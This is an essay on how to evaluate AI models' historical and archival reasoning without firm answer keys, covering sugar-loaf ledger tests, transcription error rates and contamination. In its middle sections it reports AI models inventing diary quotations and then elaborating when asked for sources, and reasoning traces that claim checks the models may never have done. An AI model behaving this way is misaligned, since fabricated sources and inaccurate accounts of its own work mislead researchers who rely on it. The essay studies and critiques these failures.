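# Evaluating AI reasoning in archival history and other expert fields without firm answer keys

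## What counts as a right answer in archival research

Archival research is the study of the past through original records such as letters, ledgers, court files, diaries and maps. Archives preserve these records, many of which survive in a single copy, and let researchers consult them. Historians now do part of this work with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can read old handwriting and search catalogs. By late 2026, the strongest models could also take an open historical question and propose an answer largely unaided. Judging such an answer requires something to compare it with, which is easy to find for some historical questions but hard to find for a great many others, for reasons that vary by question.

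### The steps of the work

*Guidelines for Primary Source Literacy* (2018), written by the SAA-ACRL/RBMS Joint Task Force for librarians, archivists and college teachers, sets out what a competent user of primary sources can do. A primary source is original evidence of a period, an event or a person. Working with primary sources can be summarized as five steps: finding a document, reading it, establishing what it is, interpreting it, and arguing from it alongside other documents. The order can vary, because a document found late can change the question and send the researcher back to searching.

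Researchers find archival documents through finding aids, which describe the contents of a collection. Schmidt's *Using Archives* compares a finding aid to a book's table of contents. Digital collections often hold only a fraction of an archive's material, and some archives list nothing online, so a researcher has to ask the staff. A model can search online catalogs, follow references between publications and suggest where a missing record might be. Some archives also offer their own AI assistants, which Finn and Khosrowi (2026) describe in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of “instant history”* as existing language models that draw on an index of the archive to answer questions in ordinary language. None of these tools can search a box that nobody has described. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the record may never have existed, may no longer exist,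 or may be held somewhere closed to the public.

Reading an old document means working out its words despite unfamiliar letter forms, abbreviations and spellings. The usual product is a transcription, a typed copy of the words, which models produce from a photograph. The University of Southampton's *AI reads centuries-old handwriting to reveal Britain’s vast historic shipping trade* (2026) describes a project in which historians scanned some 100,000 pages of port books, which record voyages, ships and cargoes from 1565 onward, and trained software on the handwriting of many different port officials. Craig Lambert, who led the work, said that the AI sped it up enormously but that the results still needed manual checking.

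The researcher must then establish who made the document, when, for whom, and whether it is an original or a copy. Source criticism is historians' term for the methods they use to do this and to decide how far to believe a document. A model works from much the same clues as a person, such as the style of the script, and can go wrong in much the same way. In *The leading AI models are now good historians* (2025), the historian Benjamin Breen describes giving OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, a photograph of a page of medical recipes from 1770s Mexico and no other information. The model correctly placed the page in the Spanish colonial period but leaned toward the late 17th or early 18th century, some decades too early.

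To interpret a document, a researcher works out what it meant to the people who wrote and read it, what its author had reason to leave out, and how it bears on the research question. To make an argument, the researcher weighs the document against others, including those that point the other way. Models have readily produced interpretations for some time, and arguments more recently. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Mark Humphries (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra identified the maker of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808, going from search to hypothesis to argument in 22 minutes with minimal prompting.

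Many current models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In archival work the trace can be informative, since it may compare two readings of a numeral or note that a date looks odd, but it is not a dependable record of how the model got its answer. In Humphries's *The Sugar Loaf Test* (2025), traces from Google's Gemini 3.0 often described checking a transcription against a ledger's own sums, and Humphries acknowledged that the model may never have done the sums. In an answer about a sale of loaf sugar, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 similarly wrote that it had inferred the weight from the price and the total, but Humphries multiplied the weight by the price and did not get the total. A trace is best treated as a set of further claims that each need checking.

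### Ground truth, sparse and contested

Ground truth is the answer a tester treats as correct when marking a model's output. For a transcription test, it might be a typed text that experts have corrected. For an archival question, it would be the actual author, date or cause, as far as anyone knows it. Testers can lack ground truth in two ways, which need different remedies.

Ground truth is sparse when few questions of the kind being tested have known answers. Isaac Newton once made a free Latin translation of a passage from a French alchemical text, and apparently no scholar had identified the French original until Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, did so with the help of GPT-6 Astra. The question of which text Newton translated has one answer, and anyone with both texts can compare them. But before Breen identified the French text, testers had no answer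 key for grading a model's proposal, and they still have none for other passages whose sources nobody has traced.

Ground truth is contested when competent experts who know the evidence still disagree. *The Historian in the Age of AI* (Campbell, 2025) discusses one such case, the Great Fear of 1789, a wave of unrest in rural France at the start of the French Revolution. Historians have long disagreed about its causes, including whether people were responding rationally to rumors or reacting in a spontaneous, emotional way.

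More archival research can add to the small stock of known answers, but it may do little to settle contested questions, because the people who disagree already know the main documents. A tester who grades a model against one historian's account of the Great Fear is measuring the model's agreement with that historian.

### What can settle a historical question

Some documents contain figures that can be used to check a transcription. In an 18th-century ledger from Albany, New York, which Humphries used in *The Sugar Loaf Test*, Gemini 3.0 pointed to two sales of rum. Thirty gallons cost £6 15s, or 54 pence a gallon at 20 shillings to the pound and 12 pence to the shilling. Three-quarters of a gallon should then cost 40½ pence, and the clerk charged 3s 5d, or 41 pence. If a reader had mistaken the 30 for a 36, the price would be 45 pence a gallon, the smaller sale should have come to about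 34 pence, and the two lines would no longer agree. Humphries later had GPT-6.2 Astra apply this kind of check to an 8,002-row transcription of the firm's daybook, correcting it against 353 images over a few hours. But arithmetic can't reveal a misspelled surname, and a total that doesn't add up may be the clerk's own mistake.

Decipherment is similar because the right key turns a whole message into readable language and a wrong one almost never does. One of Breen's examples is GPT-6 Astra's break of a German Enigma message from July 1941. This check helps only when there is a message to recover. Breen also asked Astra about a supposedly coded book by the Elizabethan occultist John Dee, and the model concluded that the text was almost entirely nonsense syllables. That may well be right, but no deciphered message could confirm it.

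Other questions only require checking the page again. When o1 transcribed the Mexican medical manuscript, it wrote "explicación poética" (poetic explanation) where the page has "phisica" (physical). Anyone who can read the script can confirm the error if the ink is legible, but blots and ambiguous strokes make the answer more a matter of opinion.

Some questions can be settled only by a record that nobody has yet consulted. Until someone finds that record, an attribution may fit everything known and still be a guess. In the case of the 1808 sketchbook, a little-known source in a paper archive later confirmed the model's answer.

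Near-consensus among specialists can also settle a question for practical purposes. The Donation of Constantine purports to be a decree in which the Roman emperor gave the pope authority over the western empire. No confession of forgery survives, but medievalists regard it as a forgery because of accumulated evidence, above all its Latin, which Lorenzo Valla showed in 1440 to be from after Constantine's time. A tester can reasonably grade answers against a consensus this firm. But the verdict is so common in textbooks that a model that gets it right may only be repeating it.

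For the last kind of question, specialists accept nothing as decisive. Breen gave o1 some notes on the psychologist William James and the statistician Francis Galton, and one of the eight interpretive frameworks it proposed was that James was defending the mind as private territory closed to Galton's statistics. Breen thought this was close to the level of his own analysis at that stage, and much like what a class of graduate students would come up with. Historians can ask whether such a reading fits the letters and whether it is fruitful, but it is hard to imagine a document that would prove it. The causes of the Great Fear are also this kind of question, at least for now. A study in *Nature* attributed the Great Fear to rational rumor-spreading, using an epidemiological model and information that ChatGPT had extracted from Georges Lefebvre's 1932 book on the subject. Campbell objects that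 the study involved no sustained work on records of the time and had no professional historian among its authors. The two sides disagree about the method as well as the conclusion, so a better-fitting model would probably not resolve the dispute.

A single archival project may include all of these kinds of questions, so a model's good score on readings that can be checked against the page gives little reason to trust its account of motives.

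### Why proof and code are different

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer. Code either runs or fails, and programmers can write tests for what it should do. *The Sugar Loaf Test* argues that coders adopted language models first because a wrong answer is apparent and the model can try again. Mathematics has a stricter check. Lean, a proof checker, accepts a formal proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. Humphries points out that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 passes Lean, although human experts have yet to understand it. Nothing comparable exists for a historical argument, which counts for little until other historians have followed it.

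The difference affects how models learn as well as how people test them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training uses scores to strengthen whatever produced the better attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the technique, favors tasks scored by a deterministic program because such scores take little compute and are the same every time. They are also hard to game if they measure what the developer actually wants. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) states that this approach is useful only where verifiable ground truth exists. Searching a specialist collection lacks it. According to *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), whether a reworded query is good can depend on an institution's own terminology, which only a subject expert can judge, and even then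 the answer is a matter of degree. Experts have too little time to make these judgments at the scale that training normally requires.

Breen reaches a similar view from the historian's side. In September 2026 he listed the conditions under which a historical problem is "tractable" for current models:

- experts have already identified it as a problem that needs solving;
- the necessary data is fully digitized and accessible;
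- it suits the models' uneven strengths, such as working across languages, advanced mathematics or searching large datasets;
- writing custom code would help;
- someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution.

Breen considers the last of these the most important, and a key reason reasoning models have advanced quickly in mathematics but not in the humanities. The list leaves a fairly narrow set of open problems: codes and ciphers, texts traced through translations and adaptations, and links between findings in separate subfields. Most archival records are excluded from the start because they haven't been digitized.

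Humphries interprets the sketchbook case more broadly, as an early sign that AI research is spreading to fields without deterministic answers. Yet it is close to the sort of problem Breen had in mind, since the answer is a single name that a record could confirm. *The Implications of Fast History* (Humphries, 2026) calls it "obscure but bounded" and acknowledges that some readers doubted it was representative of historians' work. The case does show a model handling incomplete evidence, which a proof never requires. It gives much less reason to expect progress on a question like the Great Fear, which can't be answered with a single name.

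### Why a plausible answer is weak evidence

An observation supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. Fluency is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, because a language model can write a confident, well-organized paragraph about a document whether or not it has any information about the document.

Sand (2026), a historian of Japan and author of *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, teaches with an excerpt from the wartime diary of a 16-year-old schoolgirl, Setsuko S., which her family printed privately in 2019. Neither the excerpt nor Sand's translation is online. Sand asked three chatbots what Setsuko had written about Saipan, the Pacific island that American forces took in 1944. Setsuko was in the Japanese countryside and knew of the battle from the newspapers. Gemini Pro described her as a typist living on Saipan and attributed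 to her a line from an unidentified soldier's diary. ChatGPT invented several lines of quotation. DeepSeek answered that it knew of no verifiable sources on the diary, which was correct, although it was by far the least impressive reply. When Sand asked Gemini and ChatGPT for sources, both elaborated on what they had made up.

Sand is wary of generalizing from one question about one diary, but his explanation would apply widely. Most English-language writing that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle, so a likely-sounding diary is a battle diary. Archival researchers are often looking for something unlikely, such as the girl who was somewhere else, and plausibility can then mislead them. In King's College London's *From archives to algorithms*, Stuart Dunn warns that people may come to treat AI-generated content as ground truth even where it only fills a gap in knowledge.

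A reader's satisfaction is not much better evidence that an answer is right. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that their Copilot assistant completed 85% of the historians' tasks that users brought to it. Campbell explains that a task counted as completed if the user gave a thumbs-up or, failing that, if another AI model judged that Copilot had completed it. The users were anonymous and may not have been historians, and the report did not assess whether the history was accurate.

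## Stating the claim and ruling out other explanations

The claim that a model "reasons like an expert" is hard to test because almost any impressive answer seems to support it. It becomes testable once someone names a task, a set of documents and a result that would show the claim to be false. Humphries's work on the Albany daybook is a useful case to practice on. He started from one surprising line about sugar, then spent several weeks trying to find out whether it meant what he thought.

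### One line about sugar

In October 2025 Google showed some users of AI Studio, its website for trying out models, two answers to the same prompt and asked them to choose the better one. Some of the answers came from an unreleased model that turned out to be Gemini 3.0. In *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI’s Oldest Problems?*, Humphries describes retrying a prompt 30 times or more to get a single answer from that model. After testing it on five documents from his usual set, he uploaded a page of the 1758 daybook, which a Dutch clerk had kept in English with irregular spelling. He told the model to transcribe the text exactly as written.

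One entry recorded the sale of a sugar loaf, the hard cone in which merchants sold sugar. Humphries read it as "To 1 loff Sugar 145 @ 1/4 0 19 1". The "1/4" is the price, 1 shilling and 4 pence, and "0 19 1" is the total in pounds, shillings and pence. The model wrote "14 lb 5 oz" where the page has "145".

The clerk very probably meant 14 pounds 5 ounces, because that weight fits the price and the total. The total, 19s 1d, is 229 pence, and the price, 1s 4d a pound, is 16 pence. Dividing 229 by 16 gives 14 5/16 pounds, and since a pound has 16 ounces, that is 14 pounds 5 ounces. Other ways of splitting the digits give totals far from 229 pence. At the same price, 145 pounds of sugar would have cost 2,320 pence, and 1 pound 45 ounces only 61.

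Humphries also thought the model must have worked backward from the total, converting between two old systems of measurement, and that this looked like the abstract reasoning that skeptics say language models can't do. But the arithmetic is easier than it looks, because at 16 pence a pound, an ounce costs exactly one penny. So 229 pence buys 229 ounces, and any total in whole pence would give a whole number of ounces. All that needs explaining is why 229 ounces comes out as a weight with the digits 1, 4 and 5 in that order. The obvious explanation is that the clerk wrote the weight down. If so, the correct weight would fit the total however the model arrived at it, even by a lucky guess.

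### A rival reading, a farthing short

When Humphries gave the page to GPT-5.1 in November, a typical answer was 15¼ pounds of sugar at 1s 3d a pound. *The Sugar Loaf Test* treats this as a failure of logic as well as vision, but the arithmetic is almost right. At 15 pence a pound, 15¼ pounds costs 228.75 pence, a farthing (a quarter of a penny) less than the total of 229. The clerk rounded by more than that in the smaller of the two rum sales, charging 41 pence instead of 40.5.

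| Reading of the weight | Price per pound | Cost | Difference from 229 pence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 lb 5 oz | 1s 4d | 229d | none |
| 15¼ lb | 1s 3d | 228.75d | 0.25d |
| 16 lb 6 oz | 1s 2d | 229.25d | 0.25d |
| 145 lb | 1s 4d | 2,320d | 2,091d |

Nobody proposed 16 lb 6 oz, but the table includes it to show how general the problem is. At any price up to 16 pence a pound, an ounce costs a penny or less, so the cost of some whole number of ounces will always be within half a penny of the total. If the weight and the price are both in doubt, we can't tell from the total which combination of weight and price is correct.

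The evidence against GPT-5.1's reading is the handwriting. Humphries reads the price as 1/4, and "145" looks more like 14 5 than 15¼. Another reader of the page could confirm or dispute both judgments. GPT-5.1 said it had inferred the weight from the price and the total, and that may even have been accurate, since a price of 1s 3d gives 15¼ pounds to the nearest quarter pound. Its mistake would then have been misreading one numeral.

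If a model picks whichever digits make a line balance, the arithmetic no longer provides an independent check on the reading. *TableVision* (2026), a system for recovering the structure of historical tables, separates the reading from the check by applying the arithmetic constraint afterwards, as a condition for releasing the figures. A column that fails needs a second reader to confirm it. A historian could do something similar with a ledger by having someone transcribe the prices with the weights and totals covered.

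### Splitting the claim

The October post runs together several claims that could fail separately:

- the clerk meant 14 lb 5 oz;
- the model would give that weight again for the same page;
- it got there by using the price and the total;
- it could do the same with other clerks' books.

Only the last of these comes close to "reasons like an expert", and the October result is good evidence only for the first. Humphries tried to get evidence for the second by refreshing AI Studio hundreds of times, but he never got another answer from the new model on this page.

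The third has at least two competing explanations. A reader noticed a tiny mark above the 1 that may stand for pounds, and Humphries added a note about it to his post. Another reader thought the gap between the 4 and the 5 was slightly wider than the gap between the 1 and the 4. A model that was better at reading images might simply have read "14 5", and it would then have needed much less reasoning to arrive at pounds and ounces. By November Humphries himself was giving the figures as "14 5" and calling the space "somewhat ambiguous".

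Humphries had asked for an exact transcription, so by his own instructions the "lb" and "oz" were errors. When he ran the same prompt on an updated version of the model, it almost always wrote "14 5", as instructed. At first he thought his finding hadn't replicated. Then he noticed that pounds and ounces often appeared in the reasoning traces, so he wrote a new prompt that asked the model to standardize units of measurement and convert the money to decimal pounds. With that prompt, Gemini 3.0 gave the correct weight in all 20 runs.

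Twenty out of twenty is a strong result, but on an easier test. In October the model supplied units without being asked. The November prompt asked for units, which is a fair hint that a bare "14 5" is a measurement. If Humphries had written down the October claim before retesting it, he would have had to record that the unprompted behavior mostly went away and that a different, prompted behavior was very reliable.

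One other entry is better evidence of calculation. The clerk charged 2s 9d for half a gallon of cordial but left out the price per gallon. Gemini supplied it in brackets as 5s 6d. This only required doubling 33 pence, but the model can't have copied the answer, because the price appears nowhere on the page.

### Whether the model had seen the page

Contamination is the presence of a test document, question or answer in a model's training data. A contaminated test at least partly measures memory. This is a concern whenever someone tests a model on famous documents. When Dan Cohen reported on Gemini's handwriting skills in *The writing is on the wall for handwriting recognition*, a commenter wondered whether some of the letters had been in the training data, since they were well known.

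It would be very surprising if Gemini had been trained on this page of Humphries's ledger before October 2025. Humphries photographed the ledger himself at the Albany Institute of History and Art because nobody had digitized it. The archive had cataloged it under another merchant's name for almost 200 years. It belonged to an obscure firm, Shipboy & Henry. Humphries found four references to the firm on the web and ten in Google Books, none of them about the ledger.

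That rules out recall of the page, but Humphries is clear that similar pages could still have helped. Gemini's training data almost certainly included other ledgers, from which it may have learned to expect a weight after a sugar loaf. He also allows that the data might have included a price of 1s 4d paired with a total of 19s 1d. Historians rely on the same kind of experience, so this help isn't cheating, but it does mean that a problem can be familiar even when the page is new.

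This protection also ends once the material goes online. Humphries published the line, the correct weight and the full calculation in two public posts, and he had already uploaded the page to Google's website. When he had GPT-6.2 Astra correct the whole daybook in the fall of 2026, the answer to the sugar entry had been online for a year. It is unknown whether the answer reached the model's training data, but the entry was no longer a clean test. The other pages of the daybook were better suited to testing. A tester with an undigitized source would do well to publish results from some pages and keep the rest for testing the next model.

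### Changing the document

Another way to check that a model isn't relying on memory is to alter the document so that the familiar answer is wrong. Humphries edited the image to remove the unit prices and final sums, then told Gemini that the amounts were in an invented currency of snorks, quants and kales, with 15 kales to the quant and 43 quants to the snork.

In 11 of 20 runs the model accepted this. In the others it usually objected, correctly, that the invented currency didn't fit the figures. Enough amounts remained on the page to compare the two sales of rum. In the invented currency, 30 gallons at 6/15/0 comes to 4,095 kales, or 136.5 a gallon. Three-quarters of a gallon should then cost about 102 kales, but the clerk's 3/5 is only 50. In shillings and pence the two sales agree to within half a penny. The arithmetic is a strong test here because the quantities are not in doubt and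 the wrong hypothesis is off by a factor of two.

Humphries was understandably "bewildered" by the objections. But his experiment had no way to fail, because going along with the new currency could count as flexible use of rules, and refusing could count as understanding the old ones. Humphries calls his prompt sloppy, since it asked for British pounds without giving a rate for converting snorks into them, and he concedes that the experiment left the question of pattern matching open.

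Humphries's next test was much better. Lianne Leddy, the historian he works with on transcription, handwrote a ledger page with six entries in a currency of four units. Each entry lacked a price, a quantity or a total. The prompt named the units but not their conversion rates, which the model had to work out. He gave the page to Gemini 3.0, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, 25 times each, and scored each answer out of nine, with six marks for the missing items and three for the conversion rates. Gemini did far better than the others. GPT-5.1 did well only twice, though it took nearly 9 minutes per answer and Gemini took 95 seconds.

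No model could have memorized that page or that currency. Puzzles about finding a number base are common, as Humphries points out, so the type of problem was probably familiar. He concludes that Gemini could learn new rules from a page and apply them, which seems fair. The result is still indirect evidence about the sugar line, where the question was whether the model used the total.

A tester could address that directly with a smaller alteration, using two images that differ only in the total. Suppose a clerk writes "112", evenly spaced, for a weight of sugar at 1s 4d a pound. The weight must be 11 lb 2 oz if the total is 14s 10d, or 1 lb 12 oz if the total is 2s 4d. A model that uses the total will change its answer between the images, while one that relies on spacing or the usual size of a loaf will give the same answer twice. A third image could have a total that fits neither weight,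 and the right response would be to copy the figures and note that they are inconsistent.

The third image matters because models tend to correct text as they transcribe it. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered words in 1,455 typed pages of web text and asked 15 systems to transcribe the pages. When they scrambled the letters inside English words, olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for reading documents, restored the original word 59% of the time, while Gemini-3-Flash never did. The alterations also raised one model's error rate on the untouched words to 7.3 times its usual level, so a tester who edits a document should check the unedited parts as well.

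Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, ran an experiment much closer to the ledger. They built false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 out of recorded pen strokes, so they knew exactly which digits were on the page. The correct product is 333, and they call it a repair when a model transcribes 533 as 333. A model that reads poorly will sometimes mistake a 5 for a 3 by accident, so they estimated how many repairs to expect from misreading alone by using copies in which a handwritten triangle replaced the operator, leaving nothing to calculate. On 300 new pairs of true and false equations, ten openly available models made 431 repairs, compared with about 42 expected from misreading alone. Among commercial models, GPT-6 Luna made 31, compared with 4 expected.

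This both supports and weakens Humphries's case. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama showed, with controls that the ledger posts lack, that the arithmetic on a page can change what a model writes down. But they found this in fairly small models with extended thinking switched off, so a transcription that balances isn't evidence of expert reasoning. Correcting a total can also be a mistake, because a clerk's wrong total is evidence about the clerk, and the correction removes it from the transcription.

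### Separating vision from reasoning

A model that can't read a page can't reason about it, so a low score could come from poor reading or poor reasoning. Humphries suspected that trouble reading the pages explained much of the gap between the models. To test this, he gave GPT-5.1 the invented ledger as typed text. It now found the conversion rates consistently and got five of the six missing items.

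Most of the gap therefore came from vision. The item that GPT-5.1 still missed was a sugar loaf. The total divided by the unit price came to 10.5, and the entry recorded one loaf, so the intended answer was one loaf weighing 10.5 pounds. GPT-5.1 answered either one loaf or 10.5 loaves. Gemini was right every time, whether it was given the image or the text.

Humphries interprets this as evidence of a model of the 18th-century world that GPT-5.1 lacked. But GPT-5.1 may have lacked only one fact, that merchants sold sugar loaves by weight. The prompt may also have contributed to the error, since it described the ledger as coming from a fantasy game, where the customs of colonial Albany need not apply. One item can't show which explanation is right, but ten items, each depending on a different trade custom, would start to distinguish a general grasp of the period from knowledge of one useful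 fact.

Another test keeps the image fixed and changes the question. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama asked their models for a single digit and then for the whole equation from the same image. All ten models sometimes gave the written digit when asked for it alone but the arithmetically correct one when transcribing the equation. The models almost never changed the false equations when given them as typed text. These results suggest that the models could read the digit but replaced it when transcribing the equation. The equivalent test for the ledger would be to ask Gemini for the figures after "Sugar" with the price and total cropped out.

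An evaluator can also vary the amount of thinking. In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, Humphries reports that Gemini, like its competitors, transcribed best with its thinking setting at the minimum. When he showed it a trick picture of a clock, it gave the correct time in 95% of attempts on the low setting but almost always failed on the high setting, apparently because further reasoning overrode a correct first impression. He ran the sugar-loaf tests on high. If the model gave the same weight on the minimum setting, that would show it did not need the long written-out working to reach the answer.

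### What a reasoning trace can show

A trace is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. Gemini's traces describe checking the ledger's sums, but the model may never have checked them. In one response to the snorks prompt, it described itself as "deeply conflicted" about whether to follow the instructions. Humphries points out that people don't reliably describe their own thinking either.

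Users may not even see the full trace. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for developers, describes the visible "thought summaries" as summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts. Users receive the underlying reasoning state only in encrypted form, and Google notes that a summary may be empty and that some image content may have no text summary. When a task depends on the width of a gap between two digits, the deciding step could easily be one that never appears in words.

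Other people have noticed similar traces. FromThePage's *AI With Historical Instincts?* (2026) describes a live demonstration on a page from the Riel Resistance Collection at Queen's University Archives, written in a hand that the presenter found extremely difficult. Gemini's trace picked out the places Fish Creek and Batoche and the words "Rebel" and "Battle", and connected them with the North-West Rebellion of 1885, although the prompt had given no context. The model did place the page in history, but the demonstration doesn't show whether this helped it read the French surnames. Someone could test that by masking the place names and checking whether its readings of the surnames changed.

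In general, researchers can test a doubtful trace by changing the evidence it cites and seeing if the answer changes. With openly available models, they can also intervene in the model's internal computation. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama blocked seven models from attending to the numbers being added or multiplied while the models wrote their transcriptions. The pull toward the correct digit weakened in all seven, although on the new equations the drop was clear in only one. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing their data, and they label it as such. Historians can't intervene inside Gemini, so they have to change the page it reads instead.

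### Twenty runs and one page

If the 20 correct weights were 20 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for how often Gemini gets this entry right would run from about 83% to 100%. An estimate of how often it would succeed on a merchant's ledger rests on a sample of one page, and one success in one trial gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%.

Even when treated as repeated trials, the runs may not be independent. Humphries found that Gemini transcribed the same image almost identically each time when its temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's output varies, was zero. At that setting, a second run adds hardly any information, and testing more documents would add much more. The interval's lower bound reaches 95% only after 72 independent successes with no failures, and pages by the same clerk aren't fully independent because they share his handwriting and habits. Kawakatsu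 and Ishiyama had their models read every image three times but calculated their intervals by resampling the writers, which is the right approach when the claim is about handwriting in general.

How the example was chosen also matters. Humphries picked the page more or less at random, but he picked the sugar line because the model had done something startling with it. Across dozens of pages and many models, something startling will turn up sooner or later, so an example chosen this way is a good source for a hypothesis but can't also be the test of it. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama are open about the same difficulty in their paper. Their first experiment failed by the rule they had set for it. They then chose a better measure, and they regard only a later repetition, on new equations with the criterion fixed in advance, as fully confirmatory.

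Humphries also scored the answers himself. That is hardly a problem for a weight of 14 lb 5 oz, since anyone can check the answer against the sum. It matters more for his remark that Gemini's few remaining transcription errors were on highly ambiguous text, because deciding what is ambiguous takes judgment, and he already knew which model had produced the answer. Having a colleague score unlabeled answers would have removed the doubt with little effort.

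Humphries raises several of these points himself. He calls his sample "(very) small" and his field esoteric, asks for broader testing and replication, and says that the roles of vision and reasoning need to be separated further. Yet he also writes that he struggles to call the behavior anything other than "emergent neuro-symbolic reasoning", meaning that a neural network has learned to handle symbols by rules without being designed to. One reader of the post saw a large improvement in existing abilities rather than a new kind of ability. Humphries falls back on a version of the Turing test, in which behavior indistinguishable from reasoning is good enough for practical purposes. That standard is reasonable, but applying it requires seeing a wide range of behavior, which a single page can't show.

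### Early access

Google DeepMind gave Humphries access to Gemini 3.0 for a few days before its launch, and his follow-up appeared on launch day. A year later he tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, on the same daybook and on the 1808 sketchbook. He disclosed the arrangement both times, and nothing suggests that it changed what he reported, but it is still a conflict of interest. A tester who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be generous, and a company can choose testers who already like its products. Early access also allows a favorable account to reach readers before anyone else can repeat the test.

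The issue is likely to grow. Breen wants AI companies to fund historical research and to pair groups of historians with their best models. That could well produce discoveries, but it would also make the people best placed to judge the models dependent on the companies that sell them. The usual precautions take little effort. Researchers can disclose their access, have someone without it do the scoring, and rerun the test on the public version once it is out.

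### A template for a testable claim

Before the first run, a tester needs to write down four things about a claim concerning a model's historical reasoning. The example here restates the sugar-loaf claim so that a test could disprove it. Its numbers are arbitrary, and a tester could reasonably choose others.

| Element | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the model receives and must produce | From a photograph of a ledger page, give the quantity and unit for one marked entry where the clerk left out the unit |
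| Documents | Source, number, and how the tester chose them | 100 undigitized pages from at least 20 merchants' books, selected before any model has read them, each with two altered copies that differ only in the entry's total |
| Comparison | What else attempts the same task | A second model on the same images, the first model on typed text, and a historian who knows the period |
| Failure condition | The result that would show the claim to be false | Fewer than 90 correct answers on the original pages, or fewer than 90 pairs of altered copies in which the answer changes correctly with the total |

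If a model succeeded on the original pages and failed on the altered pairs, it would still be useful for reading ledgers, but the claim that it works out the missing quantity from the total would be false.

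## Measuring transcription errors

Reading is the easiest part of archival work to score, and researchers usually score it with two error rates. Both are simple to calculate, but a transcription with a low rate on either one can still contain a mistake that ruins the page for a historian.

### Counting the edits

The character error rate (CER) compares a transcription with a reference text that someone has already corrected. It rests on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn one text into the other. Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Archives*, use the standard formula:

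CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of characters the transcription replaces with different ones, D is the number it leaves out, I is the number it adds, and N is the number of characters in the reference text. The word error rate (WER) uses the same formula but counts words instead of characters.

Suppose a fur trader wrote "Paid him 339 dollars for furrs" and a model transcribed this as "Paid him 331 dollars for furs." The trader's line has six words and 30 characters, counting spaces. The model wrote a 1 for a 9, dropped an r and added a period, which makes three edits and a character error rate (CER) of 3/30, or 10%. Two of the six words are wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 33%. The WER is nearly always higher than the CER because one wrong character makes the whole word count as wrong. Either rate can exceed 100% if a model adds enough text that isn't on the page.

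The character error rate (CER) counts all three edits the same, although only one of them changes what the trader paid. A page of 200 words has roughly 1,100 characters, so writing "331 dollars" for "339 dollars" adds about 0.09 percentage points to the CER, the same as writing a comma for a period. A page with 99.9% of its characters correct could still be useless to someone studying fur prices if the error is in the price.

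### Strict rates, modified rates and the reference text

A strict error rate counts every difference. A modified rate leaves out capitalization and punctuation, which are often ambiguous in old documents and seldom change the meaning. On the trader's line, the modified CER is 2/30 because the period no longer counts.

The modified rate in the 2024 paper also excluded corrections of old spellings, such as "employed" for "employ'd". The same rule would exclude "furs", leaving one error in 30 characters. By 2026 Humphries was counting corrected spellings as errors, so even one team's modified rates don't all measure the same thing.

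The reference text depends on many editorial judgments. English writers of the 18th century often used a long s (ſ), and an editor can keep it or type an ordinary s. If the reference keeps it and the model doesn't, strict scoring counts each one as an error. In a printed book of the period, this could add two or three percentage points to the CER even if the model read every word correctly. Some writers' capital and small letters differ only in size, and the editor has to guess which the writer meant. When damage has removed the end of a word, "pow[er]", "pow" and "[illegible]" are all defensible, but at most one will match the reference.

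Editors have no common standard for these choices. Some reproduce the original spelling and punctuation exactly, which is called diplomatic transcription, while others modernize them to help the reader. *CHURRO* (2025), a model and dataset for reading historical documents, draws on collections of both kinds but excludes those too heavily modernized to recover the original text. It also notes frequent transcription errors in some existing datasets. A model scored against an incorrect transcription loses points where it reads the page correctly.

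How an editor prepares the reference transcription can also affect the results. Humphries's team made theirs by correcting a draft from Transkribus, the specialist handwriting software most popular with historians. A proofreader can easily miss a plausible mistake in a draft, and any left in the reference would favor Transkribus and count against other systems.

### The 50-document set

Humphries and Leddy's test set consists of 50 English-language pages, about 10,000 words, written between 1761 and 1827 in 33 hands. The pages are letters, memoranda, diary entries and legal documents, mostly about the North American fur trade. Thirteen are scans of black-and-white microfilm and 11 are phone photographs. Six are somewhat blurry, and eight were shot in a dark room. The set is close to what a working historian has on file, and much less tidy than most standard test sets.

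The team keeps the pages private because public documents may be in a model's training data. An early version of Gemini 1.5 refused to transcribe nearly every document they tried from well-known collections at McGill, Harvard and the University of Michigan, stopping with the code "recitation", which Google uses when a response might repeat training data. Error rates on those public documents were several standard deviations lower than on the private set.

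The table combines the 2024 results with those Humphries reported a year later in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*.

| Tested | System | Strict CER | Strict WER | Modified CER | Modified WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Transkribus Titan | 8.0% | 19.7% | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 11.0% | 23.0% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.5% | 18.8% | 6.7% | 11.0% |
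| 2024 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7.3% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 8.9% |
| Nov. 2025 | OpenAI model | 16.81% | 23.51% | 11.9% | 16.09% |
| Nov. 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |
| Nov. 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |

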